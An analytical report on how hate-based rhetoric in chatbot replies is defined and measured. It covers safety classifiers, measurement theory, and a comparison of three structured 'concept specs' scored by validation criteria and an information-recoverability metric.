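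The Llama Guard category follows a list of hazards developed by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. MLCommons also runs AILuminate, a benchmark that sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, including hate, and uses evaluator models to decide which replies are unsafe. It then grades the chatbot from "poor" to "excellent" according to how often the chatbot gives unsafe replies compared with reference systems. A chatbot that often stereotypes people mildly could therefore get a worse grade than one that rarely fails but calls for violence when it does.

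### Classifiers that read a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models released in October 2025, takes its definition of hateful content as an input instead of learning it from labeled examples. A developer supplies a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before returning a decision. The developer can change the definition by editing the policy. The developer can also read the model's reasoning, although it may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

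The first Llama Guard also read its categories from a prompt, as general language models can, but OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to apply policies that weren't in its training data. In OpenAI's tests, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model classified fewer than half of the items correctly under every policy when given several policies at once. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better on a complex risk, and that reasoning about each text takes more time and computing power.

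The number of replies such a classifier flags depends partly on the policy's wording. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 chatbot replies each month. In January, the classifier flags 60 under a policy with a catch-all for "other identifying traits". In February, the developer switches to a fixed list of groups, and the classifier flags 45. The chatbot may have improved, or the classifier may have stopped flagging insults to homeless people because the list omits them.

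The developer can find out by rerunning the classifier on January's replies under February's policy. If it now flags 46 of them, the new wording explains nearly all of the drop. If it flags 59, the chatbot probably did produce fewer hateful replies in February, unless users were also asking for different things. This test requires the developer to keep the old replies, the exact text of both policies and the same version of the classifier.

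A vague policy causes a different problem because the classifier has to supply the definition itself. If a developer pastes in Google's ban on "hatred or hate speech", two classifiers could define those terms differently, so the result may depend on the classifier even if it looks like a measurement of compliance with Google's policy. Detailed policies can also be misapplied, even by people. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* gives the example of an Instagram post that showed homophobic slurs used against Arab LGBT people. Meta removed the post, although the person who posted it wanted to reclaim the words and Meta's policy already had an exception for that. The Oversight Board overturned the decision.

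## Arguments for and against a structured specification

If a developer gives a classifier a vague policy, the classifier's output in effect determines what counts as hate speech. The obvious remedy is a fuller definition, and a group of researchers, many of them at Microsoft, propose also giving that definition a fixed structure so that people can examine its parts separately. They take their reasoning from political science, where scholars have long had to measure concepts with disputed meanings, such as democracy.

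### Four levels of measurement

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguished four levels between a broad idea and the scores that researchers report. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, applied the scheme to AI with slightly different names. For hate-based rhetoric, the levels might look like this:

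| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to the idea | Expressions of hatred, attacks on equal standing, speech that risks violence |
| Systematized concept | The explicit account that one group of researchers adopts | Text that dehumanizes people or urges others to exclude or hurt them because of their group, with each term defined |
| Measurement instrument | The tools and procedures that produce labels | Annotation guidelines, or a judge model and its prompt |
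| Measurements | The resulting labels or scores | "Hateful" for 40 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies |

Systematization is the move from the first level to the second. Adcock and Collier think it takes more than a one-sentence definition, because researchers also need to set out the concept's parts and how it differs from related concepts. For hate-based rhetoric, these include toxicity and harassment.

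Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often skip the step of defining what they measure. Suppose a company asks a judge model "Is this reply hateful?" about 1,000 replies and reports that 4% are hateful. A critic who says the figure is too high may think the judge model misread some replies, which people could check by rereading them. Or the critic may think that mild stereotypes shouldn't count, which rereading won't settle. Since the company never stated what it meant by "hateful", nobody can say whether the judge model made mistakes, and the 4% has no definite meaning. In Adcock and Collier's example, someone who doubts a country's score of 5 out of 10 for democracy may doubt either the scoring or the definition of democracy behind it.

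Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, work through a longer example, an evaluation of text that demeans social groups. They choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They then count how often each pattern occurs in an output and add the counts:

$$D(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i(x)$$

Here $n_i(x)$ is the number of times pattern $i$ occurs in output $x$, and $m$ is the number of patterns. They wait until after this to consider who should annotate the outputs and what the guidelines should contain.

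The formula adds the counts, which gives every pattern equal weight, so a reply with three animal comparisons scores higher than one with a single demand that people be caged like animals. Someone interested in harm might want to weight the patterns differently or report them separately. That choice is part of defining the concept, and it is better to make it before hiring annotators.

Two widely used benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, illustrate the problem with skipping systematization. Both measure stereotyping by language models but define stereotypes only in general terms, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalization about a group is a stereotype. If workers disagreed, a model's score partly reflects which workers handled which items.

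### How benchmarks define their subjects

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 78.2% defined what they measured. They classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the subject had many possible definitions or no clear one. Roughly 97 benchmarks therefore had no definition and another 166 had a contested one, which is well over half of the total. Benchmarks for alignment, which test whether models behave as people want, often had contested subjects such as "harmlessness".

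Bean and colleagues recommend defining a concept precisely, stating what the definition leaves out, and measuring the concept's components separately. The last recommendation applies widely, since 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed treated their subject as a combination of several abilities or behaviors.

The review is limited evidence for structured specifications. It shows that vague concepts are common, but it doesn't test whether defining them better improves the results. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its figure for the share of contested definitions is approximate because the reviewers' agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52 over all their questions on the 46 papers that two people reviewed.

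### The concept spec format

Agarwal and colleagues call their structured specification a concept spec. It is a set of patterns, each describing one way in which the concept appears in text. They took the idea of a pattern from Corvi and colleagues, who describe what an utterance does without listing the words it might use. Each pattern $P$ has four parts:

$$P = \langle T, K, Z, \Theta \rangle$$

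- **Template** ($T$): a phrase with blanks, called slots, that describes what the text does.
- **Key terms** ($K$): definitions of the important words in the template.
- **Slots** ($Z$): the values that can fill each blank, with a definition for each value. The definition should include examples or rules for what to include and exclude. A slot can also contain further slots.
- **Theories** ($\Theta$): published accounts that justify including the pattern, such as the UN strategy on hate speech.

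One of their patterns covers text that refers to a target group and conveys a "hate expression" toward it, such as a slur, a negative stereotype or dehumanization.

The theories let critics dispute the reasons for including a pattern. For example, if a pattern cites the treaty rule on incitement, a reader can object that the rule is unsuitable for chatbots. Without the citation, the reader would have to guess why the pattern is there.

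### A pattern for group G

The template "Text that urges ACTOR to keep TARGET out of SETTING" could cover calls to exclude a group. To *urge* is to recommend, demand or praise an action in the writer's own voice, so predicting or reporting the action doesn't count. To *keep out* is to refuse people entry or remove those already there.

The slots could have these values:

| Slot | Value | Includes | Excludes |
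|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR | State | Parliament, courts, police | |
| ACTOR | Private | Landlords, employers, shops | |
| ACTOR | Anyone | Slogans and commands that name no actor | |
| TARGET | Group | All or most members of G | G's government or doctrines |
| TARGET | Individual | A person, because they belong to G | A member of G, for something they did |
| SETTING | Housing | Homes and neighborhoods | Rules that apply equally to everyone |
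| SETTING | Work | Jobs and professions | Rules that apply equally to everyone |
| SETTING | Country | Residence and the vote | General limits on visas |

The supporting theories could be Article 20(2), which covers incitement to discrimination, and the Gab manual, which covers calls for exclusion.

Here is how the pattern would apply to four sentences from earlier sections:

| Sentence | Actor | Target | Setting |
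|---|---|---|---|
| "Landlords should refuse to rent to group G." | Private | Group | Housing |
| "Parliament should bar members of group G from teaching." | State | Group | Work |
| "Group G are vermin." | No match | No match | No match |
| "I have nothing against group G, but a neighborhood goes downhill once they move in." | No match | No match | No match |

The vermin sentence needs a separate pattern for dehumanization. The neighborhood post doesn't match because it doesn't openly recommend anything. A reader who thinks it is a coded call to keep G out can propose letting "urge" cover hints. Others can then ask how an annotator would recognize a hint.

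### The case for a specification

The argument for writing specifications like this one has four steps:

1. Anyone who measures hate-based rhetoric has to decide what counts, whether or not they write the decisions down.
2. If they don't, annotators and judge models make the decisions case by case, and people who read the results can't see them.
3. A structured specification states the decisions separately.
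4. So it exposes disagreements, allows separate results for each group and act, and lets a critic dispute one part without rejecting the rest.

Wallach and colleagues mention that hate speech can be understood as speech that promotes violence or as speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. Two research teams could each hold one of these views and discover the difference only after months of comparing labels. If both teams had written specifications, they would see at once that only one had included a pattern for claims of inferiority.

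Separate results matter because an overall score can hide a great deal. Suppose two chatbots each write 1,000 replies, and every hateful reply matches exactly one pattern:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative generalizations | 31 | 4 |
| Dehumanization | 7 | 6 |
| Calls for exclusion | 2 | 30 |
| All hateful replies | 40 | 40 |

Both chatbots score 4%, but their developers have different problems to fix, and most people would be more worried about chatbot B.

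A critic can also change part of the specification. Someone who regards demands on parliament as legitimate politics could drop the "State" value and recalculate the score from the same labels. Adding a value is harder because annotators would have to reread the texts, which is a reason to start with more distinctions than the specification's writers need.

The weakest step is the claim that structure itself makes the decisions visible. A long prose manual can include them too, and the Gab manual includes many. Slots make gaps easier to notice, but writers can still fill them with poor definitions. Agarwal and colleagues also did not test whether concept specs lead to better labels, so the case for using concept specs currently depends on transparency, not accuracy.

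Specifications also take a lot of work. Wallach and colleagues concede that AI researchers will be hard to persuade to change their habits, but argue that those who already think about their assumptions should find the framework easy to use. That seems too optimistic. Even after researchers decide to exclude criticism of governments, writing a rule that two annotators apply in the same way can take days. The effort is easier to justify for a benchmark that many companies will use than for a small exploratory study.

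### Essentially contested concepts

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as democracy and art, are essentially contested. People who use them competently disagree about their proper use, and evidence and argument are unlikely to end the disagreement. These concepts have several parts, which people rank differently, and they carry a value judgment, so it matters who gets to apply them.

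Hate speech fits this description fairly well, although Gallie was mainly interested in terms of praise. People disagree about whether dignity, violence or disadvantage matters most, and calling a text hate speech condemns it. On this view, a specification seems to impose an answer where none has been settled.

Adcock and Collier accept that the meaning of democracy is contested, but researchers still have to choose one. They warn researchers not to claim that the background concept rules out every other choice. Researchers can therefore use a specification to state what they measured without claiming to have settled what hate speech really is. The choice still isn't arbitrary. If a specification of hate speech left out both slurs and calls for killing, nearly everyone would think it was about something else.

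Disagreement over what hate speech means is a reason to write a specification. If the concept has three competing meanings, the question "Is this score accurate?" may have three answers, and nobody can work out any of them until someone picks a meaning. The format also does not require all hate speech to share a common feature, so it is compatible with Brown's family resemblance view. One pattern can cover slurs and another can cover calls for exclusion, even if the two have little in common.

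The reply is weaker once other people use the specification. Kenneth Stern complained that the IHRA definition had become a tool for policing speech, and the same could happen to a benchmark if a press release or a law treats text that matches its specification as hate speech. Giving the measured category its own name may help a little, but even researchers who used the Gab corpus went back to calling its category hate speech.

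### Ideal types

*Web(er) of Hate* also suggests that a complete and accurate breakdown of hate speech may not exist. The survey claims that every working definition of hate speech is what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a simplified model that an observer builds to make sense of something complicated. Such a model emphasizes what the observer finds important and leaves out other things.

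Weber also distinguished four kinds of motive for social action: strategic goals, values, emotions and traditions. A researcher who thinks of hate speech as an emotional outburst might write a definition that covers furious insults in an online argument but misses a conspiracy theory spread calmly for political gain, or sexist remarks that a community makes out of habit. According to the survey, earlier definitions have overlooked antisemitic conspiracy theories that rely on coded language.

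The survey concludes that researchers should document their perspectives and assumptions instead of trying to write a complete definition. Many fall short of this, since 23 of the 135 datasets it covers (17%) report no definition.

Documenting a team's perspective is worthwhile, but it can't replace a specification. Suppose a team states that its members are European computer scientists who are mainly concerned with abuse of politicians. Readers can then see what the team may have overlooked, but an annotator still can't tell whether "Keep group G out of our schools" counts as hate-based rhetoric. The annotator could decide this from a specification, which already records part of the team's perspective in its list of theories.

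The argument does count against one part of Agarwal and colleagues' formal definition, the requirement that a spec's patterns "collectively cover" the ways a concept could appear in AI output. Nobody could show that a spec does this for hate-based rhetoric. Spec writers would do better to state the purpose for which they think the coverage is adequate and list the omissions they know about.

The survey also argues for tailoring each evaluation to its dataset and purpose, whereas an earlier survey favored shared frameworks and benchmarks. Tailored evaluations are hard to compare, however. Structured specifications reduce this problem because two teams with different overall definitions can still use the same definition of a specific pattern, such as a call to exclude people from housing. If they also sample and label texts in similar ways, they can compare their results for that pattern, though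 not their totals.

### Forms that a list misses

Lists of slot values are likely to have gaps. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' specs, the slot for supposedly inborn faults includes low intelligence, moral corruption, criminal nature, and disease or pollution. A text claiming that everyone in group G is physically weak or ugly fits none of these. Wallach and colleagues imagine reviewers noticing that a list of demeaning patterns omits common slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational".

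The pattern for group G also has a gap. Like the sign in McGowan's example, a hotel sign that says "No members of group G" enacts a rule and doesn't urge anyone to do anything. Changing "urges" to "urges or announces" would fix this, but specification writers might not think of it until such a sign turned up in their data.

One answer is that templates describe acts rather than words. If people start using an innocent-looking number to mean "expel group G", the template still applies, provided the annotator knows what the number means. Each slot can also include "other" for values nobody anticipated, with a short note on what the annotator found. Suppose annotators find 400 claims that G is inferior and mark 50 of them "other", and 35 of the notes mention G's looks. The specification's writers can then add a value for appearance and relabel mainly those 50 texts. Adcock and Collier treat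 such revision as a normal part of measurement.

The "other" value also has drawbacks. Annotators may use it whenever a text is difficult, and frequent revisions make this year's results hard to compare with last year's unless the specification's writers keep dated versions. Still, it is safer than trying to prevent gaps with very concrete rules. Agarwal and colleagues found some slot values that consisted only of a text search for certain phrases. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it misses the same idea in any other wording.

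### Whose values a specification contains

Choosing which groups and acts a specification covers can do harm. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that selecting some social groups gives others lower priority and may reinforce existing inequalities. They also warn that a specification may harm the groups it is meant to protect. If a developer uses measurements based on it to suppress demeaning text, a chatbot may stop helping members of those groups write about abuse they have experienced.

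But without a written definition, the labels still depend on someone's values, because the choices are left to annotators or to whatever a judge model learned in training. Wallach and colleagues argue that an explicit concept lets more people take part in the debate, including members of the targeted groups and policymakers. People who can't examine a classifier's code can still read a list of patterns and say what is wrong with it.

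This is a good reply to the charge that specifications hide their authors' values, but it doesn't give critics any power to change them. For instance, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that public feedback has led to many changes in the company's rules for its models, but that staff from across the company approve the final text. Specification writers can give critics a little more power by publishing the labels for each slot value. Critics could then calculate scores that reflect their own priorities, but only using distinctions already in the specification.

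### Judgment and detailed rules

Capable models may not need detailed instructions. A person who understands why dehumanization is wrong can recognize an example that no list anticipated, and perhaps a good model can too. Detailed rules might even make a model's answers worse if it follows them too literally.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec reflects some of this thinking by relying more on the model's judgment. But it is weak evidence that the company has turned against detailed rules on subjects like hate. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the detailed guidance OpenAI retired was about style, and models must still respect firm safety boundaries.

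OpenAI had answered the argument from judgment that March. It conceded that some rules had compensated for the weaknesses of earlier models. For instance, models once needed to be told to show their work before answering hard calculation problems, but newer ones learned to do this in training. OpenAI argued, however, that intelligence can replace detailed rules mainly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and that it doesn't determine how to weigh competing values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people who disagreed about what a model should refuse would have no text to debate, and the model would decide.

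Labeling hate-based rhetoric requires both interpreting language and deciding what the category covers. A more capable judge model should need less help recognizing a misspelled slur or a sarcastic compliment. However capable the model is, people still have to decide whether migrants should count as a target group, or whether a proposal to parliament is hateful or ordinary politics. A specification should therefore be most detailed about disputed boundaries, and it can leave much of the interpretation to the model.

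A specification can also help people measure a model, not only guide it. A chatbot with excellent judgment might never write anything hateful, but outsiders would still need a standard to confirm this. If they rely on a judge model's own judgment, the score depends on which judge they use, as it does with a vague policy. A written specification doesn't eliminate this problem, because judge models still have to interpret it, but it lets people check the labels against the text.

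OpenAI also doubts that everything important about a model's behavior can be reduced to explicit rules. The practice of writing such rules is still young. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) found little independent guidance for developers and identified eight open problems. For hate-based rhetoric, a sensible compromise is to give a judge model the reasons for each pattern along with the values, and have it report any text that fits the reasons but none of the values. Researchers could test whether the reasons help by removing them from the prompt and comparing the labels.

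## Three structured specifications of hate-based rhetoric compared

Many research teams don't have time to write a careful specification, so in May 2026 Agarwal and colleagues tested whether language models could help. They compared three concept specs of hate-based rhetoric. A model wrote one from a single prompt, a group of model agents wrote another, and the researchers wrote the third by hand from the Gab Hate Corpus paper. They did the same for digital empathy, meaning the empathy expressed in a chatbot's replies.

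The researchers offer the model-written specs as drafts for people to revise, arguing that most teams would otherwise skip systematization altogether. By that standard, a draft can have many faults and still be useful, provided that someone finds them.

### One prompt, a simulated panel and a manual translation

For the one-prompt spec, the researchers asked o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, to specify hate-based rhetoric in AI-generated text. They gave it no finished spec as an example, and it returned three patterns.

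Another model would probably have drawn different distinctions. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models write codebooks (lists of defined categories for labeling text) from the same interviews with the same prompt. One model's codebooks averaged 15 categories, and another's averaged 25. For workload, GPT-4.1 wrote three categories, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote five, with separate ones for working hours and recovery time. Each model wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of the differences may be due to chance. o3's spec might also have come out differently on a second attempt.

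The multi-agent process imitates a research team. It produced a report on the literature and a simulated discussion among eleven experts, whose roles another agent had chosen: an international human rights lawyer, a First Amendment scholar, a computational linguist, a sociolinguist, an extremism analyst, a content moderator, a community advocate, a trauma psychologist, an AI ethicist, a data annotation specialist and a policy regulator. In each round, the experts proposed kinds of text that the spec should cover, and a moderator agent merged the proposals.

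In the first round, for example, the lawyer proposed including hostility phrased as constitutional or security policy, and the community advocate proposed including identity erasure, such as systematic misgendering. The extremism analyst later added claims that a group is replacing the majority, and the content moderator added claims that a group endangers children. The resulting specification has seven patterns.

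In the abridged discussion that the paper prints, every expert contribution adds something to the concept. No expert argues for leaving anything out, although the panel included a First Amendment scholar whose stated expertise covers laws that restrict too much speech. A real First Amendment scholar would probably have objected when the panel added proposals for discriminatory laws to the concept. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) cites research in which model agents became more alike as they debated, even though each had a specific persona. Eleven simulated experts may therefore bring much less variety than eleven people would. Agarwal and colleagues say that the simulation is no substitute for real experts or affected communities.

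For the manual spec, the researchers put the definitions from *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* into the same format, as a single pattern. They had to divide up prose not written for this purpose. They warn against treating the spec's scores as evidence that people write worse specifications than models do.

### Eleven patterns

The table paraphrases the patterns and gives the main values of their slots.

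| Spec | Text that… | Main slot values |
|---|---|---|
| One-prompt | Uses derogatory content to demean or insult a protected class | Slur, negative stereotype, profane insult, mockery |
| One-prompt | Calls for, encourages or praises harm to a protected class | Violence, exclusion or deportation, loss of civic rights, economic harm |
| One-prompt | Portrays a protected class as less than human | Animal, vermin, disease or filth, object, demon |
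| Multi-agent | Refers to a target group and conveys a hate expression | Slur, negative stereotype, dehumanization, demonization |
| Multi-agent | Demands or predicts harm to a target group | Command, policy proposal, threat, prediction |
| Multi-agent | Uses a respectable frame to claim that a group has an inferior trait and should face discrimination | Law, pseudoscience, revisionist history, child protection, religious doctrine |
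| Multi-agent | Presents another group as the target group's victims and urges a countermeasure | Restrictive law, ostracism, vigilantism, violent retribution |
| Multi-agent | Insults or threatens a group in a disguised and deniable way | Code, humor, mock accent, "those people", euphemism |
| Multi-agent | Endorses or promotes a hateful ideology | Praise, recruitment, propaganda |
| Multi-agent | Adds unsolicited bias about a group, presented as fact | Stereotype, slur, prediction of violence |
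| Manual | Intends to attack a group's dignity | Call to violence, assault on human dignity; explicit or implicit framing |

The multi-agent spec distinguishes the most forms of hate, but its patterns overlap. "Genetics proves that group G are born criminals, so parliament should take away their votes" contains a negative stereotype, demands harm through a policy proposal, and uses pseudoscience to justify discrimination. If researchers added up the matches, as Wallach and colleagues did in their example of demeaning text, this sentence would count three times, while a sentence urging people to kill members of G might count once.

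Some patterns also cover less than their slot values suggest. The multi-agent spec lists the denial of atrocities as a form of revisionist history, but the template requires the text to claim that the group has an inferior trait and should therefore face discrimination. A post saying that G invented a massacre to win sympathy doesn't call for discrimination, so an annotator would have to label it as demonization, which the spec defines as portraying a group as evil conspirators or an existential threat.

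The simulated panel kept identity erasure in its final list, but the spec has no pattern devoted to it. It appears only in one of the spec's examples of hate, the flat statement that trans women are men. The only hate expressions in the pattern are slurs, negative stereotypes, dehumanizing comparisons and portrayals of the group as evil, and the statement is none of these. An annotator who follows the example would have to mark the target group and leave the expression blank.

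Both model-written specs cite Benesch's work on dangerous speech to justify their patterns on calls for harm. Her work is the source of the concern, but it doesn't justify where the patterns draw the line. In her account, danger depends on the audience and the circumstances, while the patterns concern what the text urges. The one-prompt spec defines incitement as advocacy or justification that is "likely to produce such action", which nobody can judge from a sentence alone.

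### The validation worksheet

The researchers wrote a worksheet for judging the specs, based on five earlier works about concepts and evidence from fields including political science and psycholinguistics. It has six criteria, each scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Three apply to the spec itself and three to the records of how someone produced it. The one-prompt method left no such records.

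| Criterion | What it asks | One-prompt | Multi-agent | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Are the terms defined, unambiguous and consistent? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operationalizability | Can people turn the definitions into labels or tests? | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Granularity | Are the parts fine enough to analyze separately? | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Provenance | Can a reader trace and check the reasons for each decision? | No records | 3 | 4 |
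| Completeness | Did the process consider and compare alternative accounts? | No records | 4 | 4 |
| Salience | Does the result suit the people who will use it or whom it affects? | No records | 4 | 2 |

The two model-written specs had the same scores on the first three criteria. On the process criteria, the multi-agent spec averaged 3.7 and the manual one 3.3, a difference due entirely to salience.

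One expert, a co-author of the paper, scored the specs of hate-based rhetoric. Another expert might have given different scores, so a gap of one point means little. The expert also almost certainly recognized the manual spec, because it quotes real posts from Gab.

The tie on clarity is partly due to the scale. A spec scores 1 if it contains "multiple instances" of missing, vague or inconsistent definitions that nobody has resolved. A spec with such faults can reach 3 or 4 only if its authors justified them or recommended revisions. A draft with no discussion of its weaknesses can therefore score 1 whether it has a few bad definitions or fifty. The scores show that none of the specs was ready to use, but not which was closest.

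"Completeness" is also a slightly misleading name, because the score depends mostly on comparing alternatives. A process can score well even if its specification has obvious gaps. For salience, the worksheet calls for evidence that stakeholders took part, but the scale measures how well the concept suits their needs. The multi-agent process could therefore score 4 on salience even though its community advocate was a language model.

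The researchers think the main advantage of the multi-agent process is that it records its decisions. But the discussion logs ran to more than a hundred pages each, and the experts who reviewed the two concepts couldn't examine them thoroughly. The experts also found that the sources in the literature reports weren't always relevant or deep. Still, readers can search the log for the reason a pattern is in the multi-agent spec, which they can't do for the one-prompt spec.

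### Faults in the definitions

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the main failing of the model-written specs was internal inconsistency. For example, the multi-agent spec's definition of a protected characteristic covers language, but its list of target groups omits it, so a researcher using the list couldn't report how often a chatbot attacks people for their language.

The one-prompt spec has a similar fault. Its pattern for insults lists eight kinds of protected class, its pattern for calls to harm lists six, and its pattern for dehumanization lists only race or ethnicity, religion, nationality, and sex or gender. Yet one of the examples for dehumanization compares gay people to a disease. An annotator could record that comparison but not the group it attacks. A developer who counted dehumanizing replies by group would then find none about gay people or disabled people, even if there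 were some.

Other definitions overlap. The multi-agent specification defines gender as "women, men, non-binary people" and gender identity as transgender, non-binary or gender-diverse groups. An attack on non-binary people fits both, so two annotators could choose different categories without either making a mistake. Their agreement would then fall for a reason unrelated to whether the text is hateful.

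The definition of race and ethnicity is circular, since it refers to groups "by race or ethnicity" and adds a few examples. Most annotators know roughly what race is, so the circularity matters mainly for groups that people classify in more than one way. Both model-written specs use Jews as an example of a religious group, while the manual spec puts antisemitism under race or ethnicity. A researcher who switched from the manual spec to one of the others could therefore count fewer racist posts and more attacks on religion in the same set of posts.

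The manual spec has faults too. It describes explicit rhetoric as "unambiguous in its potential to be hateful", which the expert found too broad. It also leaves the definition of sexual orientation empty. Its slot for contextual references is meant for context that reveals the speaker's intent, but the slot's only value is vulgar and offensive language. This looks like a mismatch between a slot and its values, which the researchers say appeared only in the model-written specs.

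### Information recoverability

The researchers also measured how well the labels from one spec predict the labels from another, to find out whether the three specs make the same distinctions. They called this measure "information recoverability" and used it because the specs have different slots and values, so they couldn't simply count matching labels.

They had GPT-5.4 read 2,000 posts from the Gab corpus and decide, for every slot value in each spec, whether it applied. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates probabilities, to predict each label in a target spec from all the labels in a source spec. They tested its predictions on posts that they had held out of training. The score for a label $g$ is

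$$R_g = 1 - \frac{CE_g}{H_g}$$

Here $H_g$ is the label's entropy, which measures how uncertain someone would be about the label knowing only how common it is. $CE_g$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual labels. A score of 1 means the source labels completely determine the target label, and 0 means they don't help predict it.

Suppose the target label "negative stereotype" applies to 25% of the posts. Its entropy is

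$$H = -(0.25 \log_2 0.25 + 0.75 \log_2 0.75) \approx 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

If predictions from the source spec have a cross-entropy of 0.52 bits, the score is $1 - 0.52/0.811 \approx 0.36$. The source labels remove about 36% of the uncertainty.

A high recoverability score means that two specs separate the same posts from one another, whatever labels they use. It doesn't measure agreement. If one spec labeled a post "hateful" exactly when another labeled it "harmless", each spec's labels would predict the other's perfectly and recoverability would be 1.

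To get one score for a pair of specs, the researchers added up the cross-entropies and divided by the sum of the entropies:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_g CE_g}{\sum_g H_g}$$

Common labels therefore affect the score more than rare ones. Suppose a second label, for calls to genocide, applies to 1% of posts and so has an entropy of only 0.081 bits. If the source labels barely help predict it, with a cross-entropy of 0.080, its own score is about 0.01. But the combined score for the two labels is $1 - 0.600/0.892 \approx 0.33$, not much below the 0.36 for the common label alone. The researchers also excluded labels that were too rare to test. So two specs could have a fairly good score and still differ completely on the rarest and most dangerous kinds of text.

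### How much the specs share

| Source | Predicting one-prompt | Predicting multi-agent | Predicting manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-prompt | | 0.391 | 0.345 |
| Multi-agent | 0.505 | | 0.358 |
| Manual | 0.432 | 0.372 | |

Even in the best case, the source spec removed only about half of the uncertainty about the target, so researchers who label their data with one spec can't expect to reconstruct what they would have found with another. The digital empathy specs shared even less information, with scores from 0.124 to 0.317.

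Labels from the other two specs predict the one-prompt spec's labels better than the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the one-prompt spec makes coarser distinctions. For example, its value for physical violence covers any act meant to injure or kill, while the multi-agent spec has a separate value for genocide. A post labeled as calling for genocide under the multi-agent spec almost certainly calls for violence under the one-prompt spec, but the one-prompt label for violence doesn't show whether a post calls for genocide.

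This explanation is plausible overall, but the one-prompt spec isn't coarser everywhere. It separates five kinds of dehumanizing comparison, while the multi-agent spec puts nearly all of them under one value. The multi-agent spec also has many more labels, which may help it as a source simply by giving the regression more inputs. The multi-agent and manual specs predict each other about equally well (0.372 and 0.358), which suggests that each makes distinctions the other lacks.

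The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high they could have been. GPT-5.4 presumably mislabeled some posts, and no source spec could predict random errors. It would help to label the posts twice under one spec and measure how well the first set of labels predicts the second. If that score were 0.6, 0.505 would look high. But the same model labeled the posts under every spec, so any consistent bias in its reading would make the specs look more alike. The specs also list similar groups, so part of the score may come from predicting that a post about race under one spec is about race under another.

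As a check, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeat the labeling. Its agreement with GPT-5.4 on the Gab posts ranged from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.68, depending on the spec. That is fairly good for specs that received the lowest possible clarity score. The specs' faults may not affect many posts, or the two models may have filled the gaps in the definitions in similar ways. Tamme and colleagues warn against reading too much into such consistency, since models can reliably apply even a poor category.

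The researchers also sorted posts into four bands by the share of the original annotators who had called them hateful, and took 500 from each. The annotators had disagreed about roughly half of the sampled posts. About half of the sample had a majority or a tie for "hateful", compared with about 9% hateful posts in the full corpus. This is a sensible way to find posts on which the specs might differ, but recoverability depends on how common each label is, so the scores would probably change for a chatbot whose replies are almost all harmless.

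### Two contestable examples

The model-written specs illustrate many values with a hateful sentence and a harmless one. These examples can settle questions that the definitions leave open, and some settle disputed questions without explanation.

One of o3's examples of derogatory content is the view that old people shouldn't be allowed to drive. This view could be called hateful because a ban would take a freedom from everyone above some age, including the many who drive safely, and because it may rest on a stereotype of old people as incompetent. But the speaker might be thinking of accident statistics or of a parent who drove for too long, and feel no contempt for anyone. The spec's definition requires contempt, disgust or a claim of inferiority, and the sentence doesn't clearly express any of these.

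The example also seems misplaced. It advocates excluding people from an activity, so it fits better with calls for harm, but that pattern doesn't list age as a protected class. An annotator guided by the example might flag a chatbot's summary of the case for an upper age limit on driving, even if the summary were polite and accurate.

The multi-agent spec's example of hate against migrants is a demand to deport everyone in the country illegally that uses a dismissive shorthand for them. Many people find the shorthand degrading because it reduces a person to an offense, and some speakers use it for foreigners in general. The demand also makes no exception for people with a good claim to asylum. But removing people who have no right to stay is the law in most countries, and someone can want the government to enforce it without hating migrants.

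The example doesn't make clear whether the demand or the shorthand makes the sentence hateful. If it is the demand, the spec classifies a common position on immigration as hate-based rhetoric. If it is the shorthand, a chatbot could make the same demand in official language without matching the pattern. Two annotators could agree on the example but label "The government should remove everyone without a legal right to stay" differently.

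### Fitness for model output

Much of the one-prompt spec would apply equally well to social media posts, although the prompt was about AI-generated text. Its pattern for calls to harm includes a value for authors who say they will commit the violence themselves. A chatbot might write such a sentence in a story or a draft letter, but it can't carry out the violence, and the spec doesn't specify whether to attribute the threat to the chatbot, a character or the user. None of the three specs has a rule for fiction or translation.

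Only one of the multi-agent spec's seven patterns is specific to models. It covers stereotypes, slurs and predictions of violence that a model adds without being asked, such as a stereotype about Jewish merchants in an answer about cooking. This pattern improves on definitions written for human posts because it compares the reply with the request. It would match the earlier section's example of a remark about group G in an answer about apartments, without anyone having to decide what the chatbot intended.

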